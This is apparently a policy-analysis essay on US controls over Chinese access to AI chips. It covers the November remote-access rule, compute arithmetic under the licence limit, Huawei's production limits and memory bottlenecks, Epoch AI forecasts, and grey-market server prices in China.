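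The exception will also be hard to police. A cluster that ranks videos can train a language model the next day, and cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what their customers run. They could monitor this without reading anyone's data, because training a large model produces heavy traffic between servers for weeks. Distinguishing it from the training of a big recommender system would take more work.

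Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days to get a licence to continue. Counting from 19 November, the deadline is 17 February 2027. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would exempt them from. BIS threatens data centres that miss the deadline with "future export restrictions". That gives a data centre that wants Nvidia's next chips a strong reason to comply, but one that has already installed everything it needs has much less reason to.

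The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case, whereas it normally presumes denial for direct sales of such chips to China. The rule could therefore end large-scale renting or only create a record of it, depending on how officials use their discretion. They also have to run a licensing system that their agency didn't design. BIS announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

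### What fits under the limit

A customer can rent at most 757 H100s under the limit. As calculated earlier, a training run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10^26 operations) would take 53 years on that many chips. At the same 40% utilisation, a run of 2 × 10^25 operations, a common estimate for GPT-4, would take about two years (773 days) with GPT-4's original training methods. If the compute needed has fallen by two-thirds every year for four years, training a model as good as GPT-4 would take less than two weeks.

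Newer chips don't change the result much because the limit counts TPP. A customer can rent 333 B200s, with the same combined arithmetic speed as the 757 H100s. The limit is stricter for B300s. National Law Review lists the B300 at a TPP of 54,000, 50% more than the B200, so the customer can rent only 222. But the extra TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, so 222 B300s do about a third less work in 16-bit training than 333 B200s.

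The limit is low by past standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and in May 2025 BIS suggested in guidance looking closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The chips in a rental at the new limit draw about half a megawatt.

Yet the limit is still too high to stop some of the uses that worry BIS. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among them. If each H100 serves 30 users at once, 757 of them can run a model with 70 billion weights for more than 20,000 users. A team could use that much computing power to search extensively for software vulnerabilities and to adapt an existing model to the job. The limit makes more sense as a control on training than on uses like these.

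### Renting from several providers

A customer can stay under the limit at each of several providers. In the customer's best case, all the chips work together as well as they would in one building.

| Unlinked providers, 757 H100s each | Total H100s | Run of 5 × 10^26 | Run of 2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 757 | 53 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 7,570 | 5.3 years | 77 days |
| 50 | 37,850 | 13 months | 15 days |
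| 132 | 99,924 | 146 days | 6 days |

Chips rented at separate sites wouldn't work together that well. Training a model with 500 billion weights takes about 8 terabytes of memory, so each site could hold its own copy, but the sites would have to combine their corrections to the weights. At two bytes per weight, the corrections come to a terabyte, which takes 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A training step may take less than a minute, so the sites would have to work separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. This makes the model somewhat worse, and probably more so as the number of sites grows.

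Pooling corrections might also legally turn the sites into linked data centres. But the providers might not know about it, and a seller who doesn't know hasn't broken the rule. The customer could also rent through shell companies, which Tan expects to be a serious problem.

Many jobs don't need the sites to communicate. A developer can use ten providers to run separate experiments, generate attempts for reinforcement learning or serve different groups of users with almost no loss. Splitting is therefore a poor way to get around the rule for a frontier model's main training run, but a good one for most other work. A developer could do that other work on rented chips and keep its own H200s or Huawei chips for the main run.

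Each cloud provider sees only its own part of a customer's rentals, so BIS could make it harder to split rentals among providers by having them report every Chinese customer above a much lower level, perhaps 100 H100s, and adding up the totals itself. Reporting would put very little burden on honest customers, whereas cutting the licence limit to 100 H100s would produce a very large number of applications.

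### Compute rented inside the United States

The November rule doesn't apply to data centres in the United States. Chips that stay in the country haven't been exported, and the rule refers to foreign data centres throughout. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so the rule leaves out by far the largest supply of chips. Distance doesn't stop customers abroad from renting them, because a delay of a tenth of a second in receiving instructions makes little difference to a training run.

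Little is known about how much computing power Chinese companies rent inside the United States. Tan suggests that they have preferred to rent in other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily on American soil. If so, the rule may push some of them to rent in the United States, where the government can watch them better. But it would be strange to regulate small rentals abroad and not much larger ones in the United States, for example by requiring a licence for 800 H100s in Osaka but not for 80,000 in Texas.

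The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access as it does exports, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Senate text covers cloud infrastructure services for governments, companies and people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill had not become law by mid-November.

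### Was it legal before?

BIS now claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since October 2023, when it began to require a licence for advanced chips sent to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS reads this as covering chips for a data centre where a Chinese company buys the capacity or remotely uses more than half of it. It encourages companies that have broken the rule to report themselves.

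The claim is most persuasive for a data centre built for a single Chinese customer. The chips in it are "for" that customer in any ordinary sense, and the 2009 opinion was about providing computing power as a service, not shipping chips. The claim is much weaker for a cloud company that bought chips for general use and later found a large Chinese customer.

BIS's past conduct also counts against its position. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS told companies that supplying chips to data centres to train models for Chinese customers was a red flag for possible military uses. It would have been odd to warn about possible military uses if such shipments were already illegal whatever their use. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's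 position "contestable", and WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule.

Prosecutors would struggle to win criminal cases over the older deployments, because they would have to show that a company wilfully broke a rule that BIS had not publicly interpreted this way. The claim can still change what companies do, because few data-centre operators want to argue with the agency that licenses their next shipment. Nvidia told data-centre operators in November that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That matches the 50% test, which is very loose by itself. A data centre with 210,000 H100s could rent 100,000 to one Chinese customer, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in five months.

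### The burden on allied countries

A data centre in Germany or Japan can still buy American chips for ordinary customers, but it now has to prove who those customers are. Katten advises operators to write audit and termination rights into their contracts, and lenders to check for Chinese tenants before financing a data centre. Resellers are a particular problem because a data centre that rents to one may not know who uses the chips.

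Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. If BIS refuses a licence, the operator loses a tenant it may have planned the whole site around. Some operators will easily find other customers while chips are scarce. Others may consider Chinese hardware, although China currently has few AI chips to export.

Governments in the region also have reason to object to American officials deciding who may rent data centres on their soil. Commerce could use import restrictions and Entity List designations against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia has chosen to cooperate at least in part, and its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

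### A lever or a leak

The main argument for allowing rentals is that the United States can end them. A chip sold to China cannot be recovered, whereas the owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer's access in minutes. Until then, American companies earn revenue and intelligence agencies may learn something about Chinese AI. Tan adds that the threat to cut off access works only once, so using it early wastes it, and that Beijing can retaliate. China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 after the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies.

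The trouble with this argument is that the renter can keep the model it trains. A model with a trillion one-byte weights also takes up a terabyte, so a Chinese company can copy it home in 13 minutes. Ending the rental the next day would stop the company's next model but not the one it has just finished. Ending a rental would do more damage to a company that serves its customers from rented chips, because inference needs chips every day.

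Renting therefore gives fairly good leverage over inference but poor leverage over training. This leverage weakens if Chinese companies expect it to be used, because they can finish important training runs first, and the 90-day deadline gives them time to do so. A cluster as large as the one ByteDance reportedly rents from Oracle could complete three training runs the size of Grok 4's before 17 February.

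Beijing has already complained that the rule breaks an understanding between the two governments and has promised "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule may therefore harm US relations with China even if BIS approves most of the applications.

Case-by-case review allows a compromise. BIS could license inference for a few months at a time, refuse large training runs, and require the data centre to report heavy traffic between servers. A Chinese company would then depend on chips that the United States could withdraw, but could not use them to train a model that would make it less dependent.

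## Forecasting how soon Chinese chips can replace the withheld ones

The value of US controls on selling and renting out American chips depends on how quickly China can make its own, which the United States can't withdraw. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined arithmetic speed of 880,000 H100s. By May, Chinese companies had asked for licences to buy more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips. If each of those counts as one H100, a year of Huawei's output would replace about a quarter of them. The requests may overstate the need, because buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they want.

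### Finding the lowest limit

An AI chip with HBM needs processor dies, memory stacks and a place on a packaging line, and extra supplies of one don't make up for a shortage of another. A forecast therefore takes the lowest of three limits and subtracts the units that packaging ruins:

finished chips = packaging yield × lowest of (good dies / dies per chip, good stacks / stacks per chip, packaging starts)

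Take the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's newest chip with HBM. It has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each and four memory stacks. Roughly 140 such dies fit on a wafer. The share that work depends on their size, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. By the same formula, 35% of the 950DT's smaller dies would work, compared with 18% of the 665-square-millimetre dies in the older Ascend 910C. The smaller dies would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon per wafer, which is probably why it chose them.

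Suppose each memory stack contains eight dies of 110 square millimetres. A wafer holds about 580 such dies, enough for 72 stacks if they all worked.

| Limit | Calculation for one year | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 120,000 wafers × 140 dies × 35% good ÷ 2 per chip | 2.9 million chips |
| Memory | 100,000 wafers × 72 stacks × 25% good × 75% for Huawei ÷ 4 per chip | 340,000 chips |
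| Packaging | 1 million starts | 1 million chips |

Memory limits output the most. If 75% of units survive packaging, Huawei gets about 250,000 finished chips, equivalent to about 130,000 H100s. Doubling the number of processor wafers wouldn't raise that total. Raising the memory yield to 70% would provide enough stacks for 945,000 chips, and packaging would then be close to limiting output instead.

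The packaging figure is a rough minimum, inferred from a shipment forecast. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025. To ship that many, its packagers must have been able to start packaging about a million units.

The memory figure allows for the time it takes to make a chip. Epoch AI uses an estimate that CXMT, which mostly makes DRAM (ordinary computer memory), will raise the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so only wafers started by July count towards 2026. With steady growth, that is about 100,000 wafers, compared with 360,000 for a full year at 30,000 a month.

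Epoch AI's own model puts the number of 950DTs made with Chinese memory in 2026 at about 240,000. This is close to the example's result but only weakly confirms it, because the example uses Epoch AI's wafer numbers and its assumption about Huawei's share.

A shortage of one component also limits only the chips designed to use it. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei couldn't make even a million chips in 2026. Their estimate that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips was about right. But Huawei also designed the 950PR, which probably uses a slower, more plentiful type of memory that Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for leading models. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 of these chips in 2026.

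In the leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder put Huawei's 2026 capacity at about 750,000 chips, half of Epoch AI's total. He may have been counting only the 950PR.

### Processor dies without EUV

SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints with deep ultraviolet light, whose longer wavelength makes coarser patterns. It gets finer features by dividing one layer's pattern among several masks and printing them one after another. Each exposure has to line up with the last, and each adds cost, time and a chance of defects. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that fewer than half of the chips SMIC made on its 7-nanometre process worked, compared with 90% at TSMC.

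SMIC's best process in volume production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's process for Nvidia's next generation of chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%, and Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to last until 2030.

Wafer capacity is less of a problem. Patel and colleagues conservatively put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and the worked example uses only 10,000. Huawei is also building its own factories. The lack of EUV machines therefore mainly makes each chip weaker, while the number of chips depends on the memory supply.

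That could change if SMIC has to take over work from TSMC. Patel and colleagues pointed out that SMIC could spare wafers for Huawei partly because other Chinese companies were having their phone chips made in Taiwan. Since November 2026, TSMC has had to presume that those phone chips are controlled. If BIS refuses to license them, the phone companies will compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

### Chinese memory

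CXMT began making HBM3E in small quantities in 2026, about two years after SK hynix and Samsung. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites two unnamed people who put its yield at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK hynix. One expected limited production to start by the end of the year, and one said the memory performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. People familiar with CXMT place it three to five years behind the leaders, according to The Tribune's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*.

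Stacking is hard even for a company as experienced in DRAM as CXMT, because each added layer makes the whole stack more likely to fail, as each added step does in packaging. Improving the success rate per layer from 90% to 97% increases the share of eight-layer stacks that work from 43% to 78%. Small improvements at each step can therefore raise output quickly, which is one reason forecasts of Chinese memory production vary so much.

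Huawei may not get most of these stacks. Epoch AI assumes Huawei receives 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, but Cambricon and Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, are the companies reportedly testing the HBM3E. They could use it in products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

Huawei says it designs the memory for the Ascend 950 itself but hasn't named the manufacturer. Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, wrote in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Epoch AI thinks the 950DT's memory could come from CXMT, from the smaller Chinese company XMC, or from smugglers. Until someone takes apart a 950DT and identifies the memory's maker, Huawei's sales of the chip are poor evidence that China can make HBM at scale.

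Beijing's requests suggest that memory is the tightest limit. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks in 2025, Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its HBM controls but didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

### Controls on manufacturing equipment

US controls on chipmaking machines are meant to keep these limits low, and have probably worked best on lithography. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

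Controls on other machines have more gaps, because many suppliers are Japanese or Dutch. The US usually exempts companies in allied countries that have their own export controls. But those governments often adopt matching rules six months later or not at all, and in the meantime Chinese factories order years' worth of machines. Japan and the Netherlands also had no matching controls on re-exports, so a restricted machine could reach China through a third country. Patel and colleagues add that ASML could still sell China an older lithography machine, the NXT:1980, which can make 7-nanometre chips at high cost.

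A stockpile of chipmaking machines is more useful than a stockpile of memory. Huawei could use each imported HBM stack only once, and Epoch AI expects the supply to run out in 2026. An etching machine can process wafers for many years if its owner can get parts and service. New equipment controls therefore have little effect on current output and mostly limit later expansion. CXMT bought years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List, but it still wasn't on the list in September 2025.

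The next gap in the controls may be equipment for stacking chips. From 2030, Huawei plans to place one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines. The wafer bonders this requires are mostly outside US controls. Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and so less likely to contain defects. If dies can't be tested before bonding, about half of two-layer stacks would work at phone-chip size, but only 1% to 2% would work at 800 square millimetres.

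### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei says each generation of its chips will be roughly twice as fast as the one before. That looks ambitious compared with Huawei's own record, but not compared with Nvidia's.

| Chip | Planned launch | Approximate speed at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | Half an H100 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | Half an H100 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | One H100 |
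| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | Two H100s |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | Four H100s |

The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei moved up the launch of its 960DT chip from late 2027. But an earlier launch doesn't mean Huawei will produce more chips, and its chairman didn't explain how the company would overcome its production bottlenecks.

The 970 should be about as fast as Nvidia's B200, which came out four years earlier. It is supposed to be four times as fast as the 950, but SMIC's next process raises transistor density by only a fifth. Unless the design becomes much more efficient, each 970 will need more than three times as much processor silicon as a 950. It is also supposed to have 3.6 times the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, so it will need faster memory stacks or more of them. By 2028, the same number of wafers and stacks will therefore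 produce fewer chips, although each will be more powerful.

### What linking weak chips can make up for

Huawei plans to link 8,192 chips in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, its largest system in late 2026, up from 384 in CloudMatrix. The company says that clusters of up to 100,000 chips will soon be possible. A hundred thousand 950DTs have the arithmetic speed of about 50,000 H100s. They could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 290 days at 40% utilisation, or about 580 days at 20%.

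Utilisation depends heavily on the links between chips. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, every chip can send data to any other at 900 gigabytes a second, even when all of them are sending at once. Outside the rack, the rate drops to 100 gigabytes a second per chip. Huawei's system has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Each chip can send about 1,000 gigabytes a second into the network, but transfers between groups may be slower because many chips share those connections.

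This layout suits mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. An operator can put different experts on different chips, which gives the model a large combined memory. The chips mostly exchange small messages, so the bandwidth of the links matters less. Other kinds of work send large amounts of data across the whole system, which leaves more chips waiting for it.

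Linking chips together can't make up for having too few of them. In 2025 Huawei announced a still larger system of 64 SuperPoDs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025). Each such system would need more than 524,000 950DT chips, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 in 2026, including those made with smuggled memory. DeepSeek alone hopes to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia, and TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to use them only for inference.

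More chips also need more electricity. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much calculation as Chinese ones for the same power, according to an estimate in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. A Chinese data centre with the same power supply as an American one would therefore have 40% as much computing power. China has plenty of electricity, so this raises costs but doesn't prevent large clusters. Huawei's approach would be much less attractive to a country short of power.

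Software is another weakness, but an easier one to fix. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, although its data sheet suggests 76%. Huawei's programming platform, CANN, is newer than Nvidia's CUDA, and developers have complained of crashes and poor documentation. More use should expose the faults and help Huawei fix them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is right, large training runs on Chinese hardware are already possible, though probably harder than on Nvidia's.

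### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce chips with the combined computing power of about 23 million H100s in 2026. Huawei's estimated output, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, is less than 4% of that, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. For 2028, Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output will be about 1% of Nvidia's if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM.

These two figures count different things, so the three-quarters drop between them doesn't mean Huawei's share will fall that much. The 2026 figure includes stockpiled and smuggled memory and 750,000 chips without HBM, while the 2028 figure excludes them. Counting only chips made with Chinese HBM, Huawei's share would be about 0.5% in 2026 and would double by 2028. Excluding chips without HBM makes a big difference because one of them, the 950PR, accounts for more than 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026. Huawei's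 published plans don't include more such chips, but the company could change its plans if HBM stays scarce.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Arithmetic speed per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total arithmetic speed | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

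The third row is the product of the first two. These rows imply that a control on memory matters less as CXMT expands, while China's lack of EUV machines and TSMC's processes matters more. The last row is a better guide to inference, where Huawei is less far behind.

Epoch AI also calculated that smuggling ten times as much HBM as China could supply to Huawei in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to 11% of Nvidia's. That would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible. Smuggling a tenth as much seems more plausible and would double Huawei's output of chips with HBM.

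### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses these chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its computing power at 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% as much as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Huawei doesn't publish the number of chips there, so Epoch AI estimated it from satellite images. It counted and measured the cooling equipment on each building, calculated how much heat the equipment could remove, and used that to estimate how much electricity the computers draw. It checked this estimate against the capacity of the site's substation and backup generators. It then used Huawei's past sales to judge which chips were inside, and estimated that there were about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch AI couldn't tell from the cooling and electrical equipment how many of the racks were full, so it relied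 on a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area.

At 40% utilisation, Horinger could complete the Grok 4 training run in about six months. So although the site has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, Huawei might be able to train a model as good as the best of mid-2025 if it used the whole site. However, most of the chips probably contain the TSMC dies and Korean memory that Huawei obtained before 2026, so the site is weak evidence of what China can build without them.

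A campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, has Huawei chips and is larger than Horinger. It has 123,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), and ByteDance may use it. Epoch AI projects that Ulanqab will reach 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027 and Horinger 141,000 in early 2028. The growth at Ulanqab alone would take more than 500,000 Ascend 950s. Satellite images can show that the buildings will be ready, but not that Huawei will have made the chips.

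### Why other forecasts are higher

The most optimistic forecasts are often about something other than a share of world computing power. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86% of China's AI chip market in 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. A country's suppliers can dominate its market simply because foreign ones are shut out, so this forecast and Epoch AI's could both be right. Morgan Stanley put the whole market at $67 billion, which would make the Chinese share about $58 billion for the year, roughly half of what Nvidia's data-centre business earned in a single quarter of 2026.

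Other forecasts do conflict with Epoch AI's.

| Forecast | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2028 | About 1 million H100e from Huawei | Only Chinese HBM |
| Epoch AI, 2028 | About 11 million H100e | Smuggled HBM at ten times the Chinese supply |
| Epoch AI, optimistic case for 2030 | 12 to 18 million H100e | China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% for HBM |
| Patel and colleagues, 2026 | More than 5 million 910Cs | Enough HBM for every processor die |
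| Futurum, 2028 | China no longer depends on foreign HBM | China can make HBM4-class memory |

*Escape Velocity*, by the market research firm Futurum, describes China as one generation behind in HBM, which is fair for CXMT's samples. The report's 2028 date is also close to Huawei's plan, which Epoch AI thinks requires memory between HBM3E and HBM4 by the end of that year. But a company can make a generation of memory years before it makes enough for a million chips, and production at a 25% yield uses almost three times as many wafers per good stack as production at a 70% yield.

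The forecasters disagree mainly about how fast CXMT's yield will rise and how many ordinary memory lines it will convert to HBM. CXMT has good reasons to keep some of those lines, because memory for computers and phones is profitable and its customers in those markets are short of supplies too. But Beijing could order it to convert them, which is the main reason to take the higher forecasts seriously. Patel and colleagues thought China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers, but only after it had installed the right tools.

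Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei's 2030 output is only 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. That would still be 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output, and enough to train many models as good as today's. Chinese chips may therefore replace the chips Washington withheld in 2026 well before they match the newest American ones.

### Did the controls speed up China's industry?

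Critics argue that the controls gave China the motive to build a chip industry that will eventually make the controls useless. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a 2025 claim from inside Huawei that Chinese chip companies had already largely overcome the restrictions.

China had decided to build its own AI chip industry before the first AI chip controls in October 2022. Its 2017 national AI plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030 and named hardware as a weakness. Huawei released its first Ascend training chip in 2019. In 2020 it lost access to TSMC's chip manufacturing, which gave it a strong reason to look for Chinese suppliers.

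Huawei lacked customers before the controls, when Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market and developers had little reason to put up with worse chips and software. By May 2025 Nvidia's share had dropped to 50%, according to its chief executive. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's spending on chipmaking machines also rose, from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, 27% more than in 2023. That implies about $5.7 billion in 2023, so most of the increase came in the first full year after the controls.

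The timing doesn't prove that the controls caused all of this. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first rule and raised demand for AI chips everywhere. The factories may also have been a delayed response to Huawei losing access to TSMC in 2020. Still, Chinese companies would very likely have bought fewer Ascends if they could have bought H100s freely.

The controls, however, reduced the supply of Chinese chips. Biren, a Chinese start-up, released a chip in 2022 that was slightly faster than the H100 on paper, but the controls on TSMC's sales stopped Biren from making it in large numbers. Patel and colleagues think that without the controls Huawei could have made enough Ascends to serve Chinese models at scale, presumably by buying dies in Taiwan and memory in South Korea. Much of Huawei's growth in 2024 and 2025 depended on those components.

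The controls seem to have sped up China's efforts while holding down its output so far, and these two effects come largely from different rules. Refusing to sell China finished chips sends customers to Huawei, while restricting memory and chipmaking equipment stops Huawei from serving them all. Relaxing the equipment controls while keeping the chip controls would be the worst combination, because Huawei would keep its protected market and gain the means to supply it. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, before or around the time of the December HBM control, so even its progress in memory isn't clearly a result of that rule. If CXMT's yields approach those of SK hynix by 2028 and Huawei's output grows without foreign parts, the critics' argument will look much stronger.

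## Working out what the controls cost, and whether the cost deters

Huawei's limited output matters less to a Chinese company that can get other chips at a price it is willing to pay. Comparing what Chinese and American buyers pay for these chips gives a rough idea of how much of a burden the controls impose, and whether anyone might decide that a frontier model isn't worth the money.

### Smuggled servers

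Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips resold for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price through 2025. In one deal it lists, a broker sold chips worth $180 million for $230 million, and in another the buyer paid $103 million for chips worth about $50 million. The premium has since become much larger, at least for Nvidia's B300, which dealers sell in servers of eight.

*Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, published in The Standard, reports the first sharp rise, as described by Reuters' sources. The mid-2026 price in the table comes from the Financial Times, as retold by Thubron in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The autumn prices come from *倒卖B300* in the Chinese business magazine Caijing. The last row gives price quotes that Washington Post reporters collected in Shenzhen, according to Ferreira (2026) in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers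 are openly for sale in China*.

| Date | Price of an eight-B300 server in China | Multiple of the US price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.57 million) | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | 1.8 |
| Mid-2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 2 |
| September 2026 | Over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | 4 |
| 10 October 2026 | Over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | 4.6 |
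| Late November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | 5.5 to 6 |

The multiples use a US price of $500,000 for 2025 and $550,000 for 2026. Most of the Chinese prices are dealers' asking prices, and many of those offers may never lead to a sale. Caijing followed a broker who spent two months looking for B300s and buyers without completing a deal. A Shenzhen trader told the Post that demand is very low above a certain price, according to The Insider's *WP*.

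In September a server cost 10.3 million yuan if the buyer agreed to wait four to eight weeks for delivery, about a third less than one in stock. Part of that discount compensates for the risk that the seller won't deliver. If a seller agrees to a price of 7 million yuan and the market price then rises to 13 million, breaking the contract and paying a penalty of 30% of the contract price still leaves the seller 3.9 million better off. Buyers also can't rely on Nvidia for repairs, because it refuses to repair smuggled systems.

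AI chips have become scarcer everywhere, so the controls explain only part of the rise. Renting a B300 cost $4.55 an hour in November 2025 and $7.19 a year later, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. If the US price of a server had risen as fast as rents, it would be about $790,000, and the Chinese premium would be roughly fourfold instead of sixfold.

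That is still a large premium, and its timing suggests that enforcement contributed. Reuters' sources linked the spring rise to the Supermicro prosecution in March. After the remote-access rule took effect in November, sellers outside China offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres with Chinese customers, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Rents outside China fell by 7%, while Shenzhen dealers raised their prices. A worldwide shortage alone would have pushed up both.

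At $3.2 million, a server costs as much as renting eight B300s abroad for more than six years. That price is hard to justify when the chips will probably be useful for frontier training for about four years. Buyers who pay it presumably can't rent abroad, or expect that they soon won't be able to.

### What Huawei charges

Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan ($37,300) for an Ascend 950DT in September 2026, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to Mint's *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. The article's unnamed sources attributed the increase to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese chipmakers often buy on the grey market for several times the price elsewhere. The export control on memory therefore raises the price of Chinese chips as well as limiting their number. *Huawei-Aktie* reports that Huawei blamed a global shortage, and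 that the new price was about the same as an Nvidia B200's.

The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, and the 950DT about 1,000 trillion. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, which Guancha's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%* gives as 4 terabytes a second for the 950DT, half the B200's.

| Chip | Price | H100e | Price per H100e | Price per TB/s of memory bandwidth |
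|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | $37,300 | 2.3 | $16,000 | $4,700 |
| Nvidia H200 (licensed) | $27,000 | 1.0 | $27,000 | $5,600 |
| Huawei 950DT | $37,300 | 0.5 | $74,000 | $9,300 |
| Huawei 910C | $16,400 | 0.8 | $21,000 | $5,100 |

The 950DT costs 4.5 times as much as the B200 per unit of arithmetic performance, but only twice as much per unit of memory bandwidth. It is therefore a much worse value for conventional training than for inference.

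The older 910C looks surprisingly cheap at 110,000 yuan a board, and rental prices give reason to doubt that figure. A 910C server rents for 66,000 yuan a month, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*. If the server has eight boards, the rent would cover their cost in 13 months. An H100 server offered at 3.4 million yuan and rented for 87,000 a month would take more than three years to recover its price. Either Huawei is rationing the 910C and selling it well below its market value, or each board has only half of the two-die chip, in which case the price per H100e doubles to about $41,000.

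### Rents inside China

Server rents in China suggest that customers care a lot about memory. An H200 server rented for about 134,000 yuan a month in September, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. That is 54% more than an H100 server, although the two have the same arithmetic speed. The H20 has 15% of the H100's speed but rents for nearly half as much. Its rent is 39,000 to 46,000 yuan a month, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *910B4 Breaks 20,000, H800 Hits New Low*.

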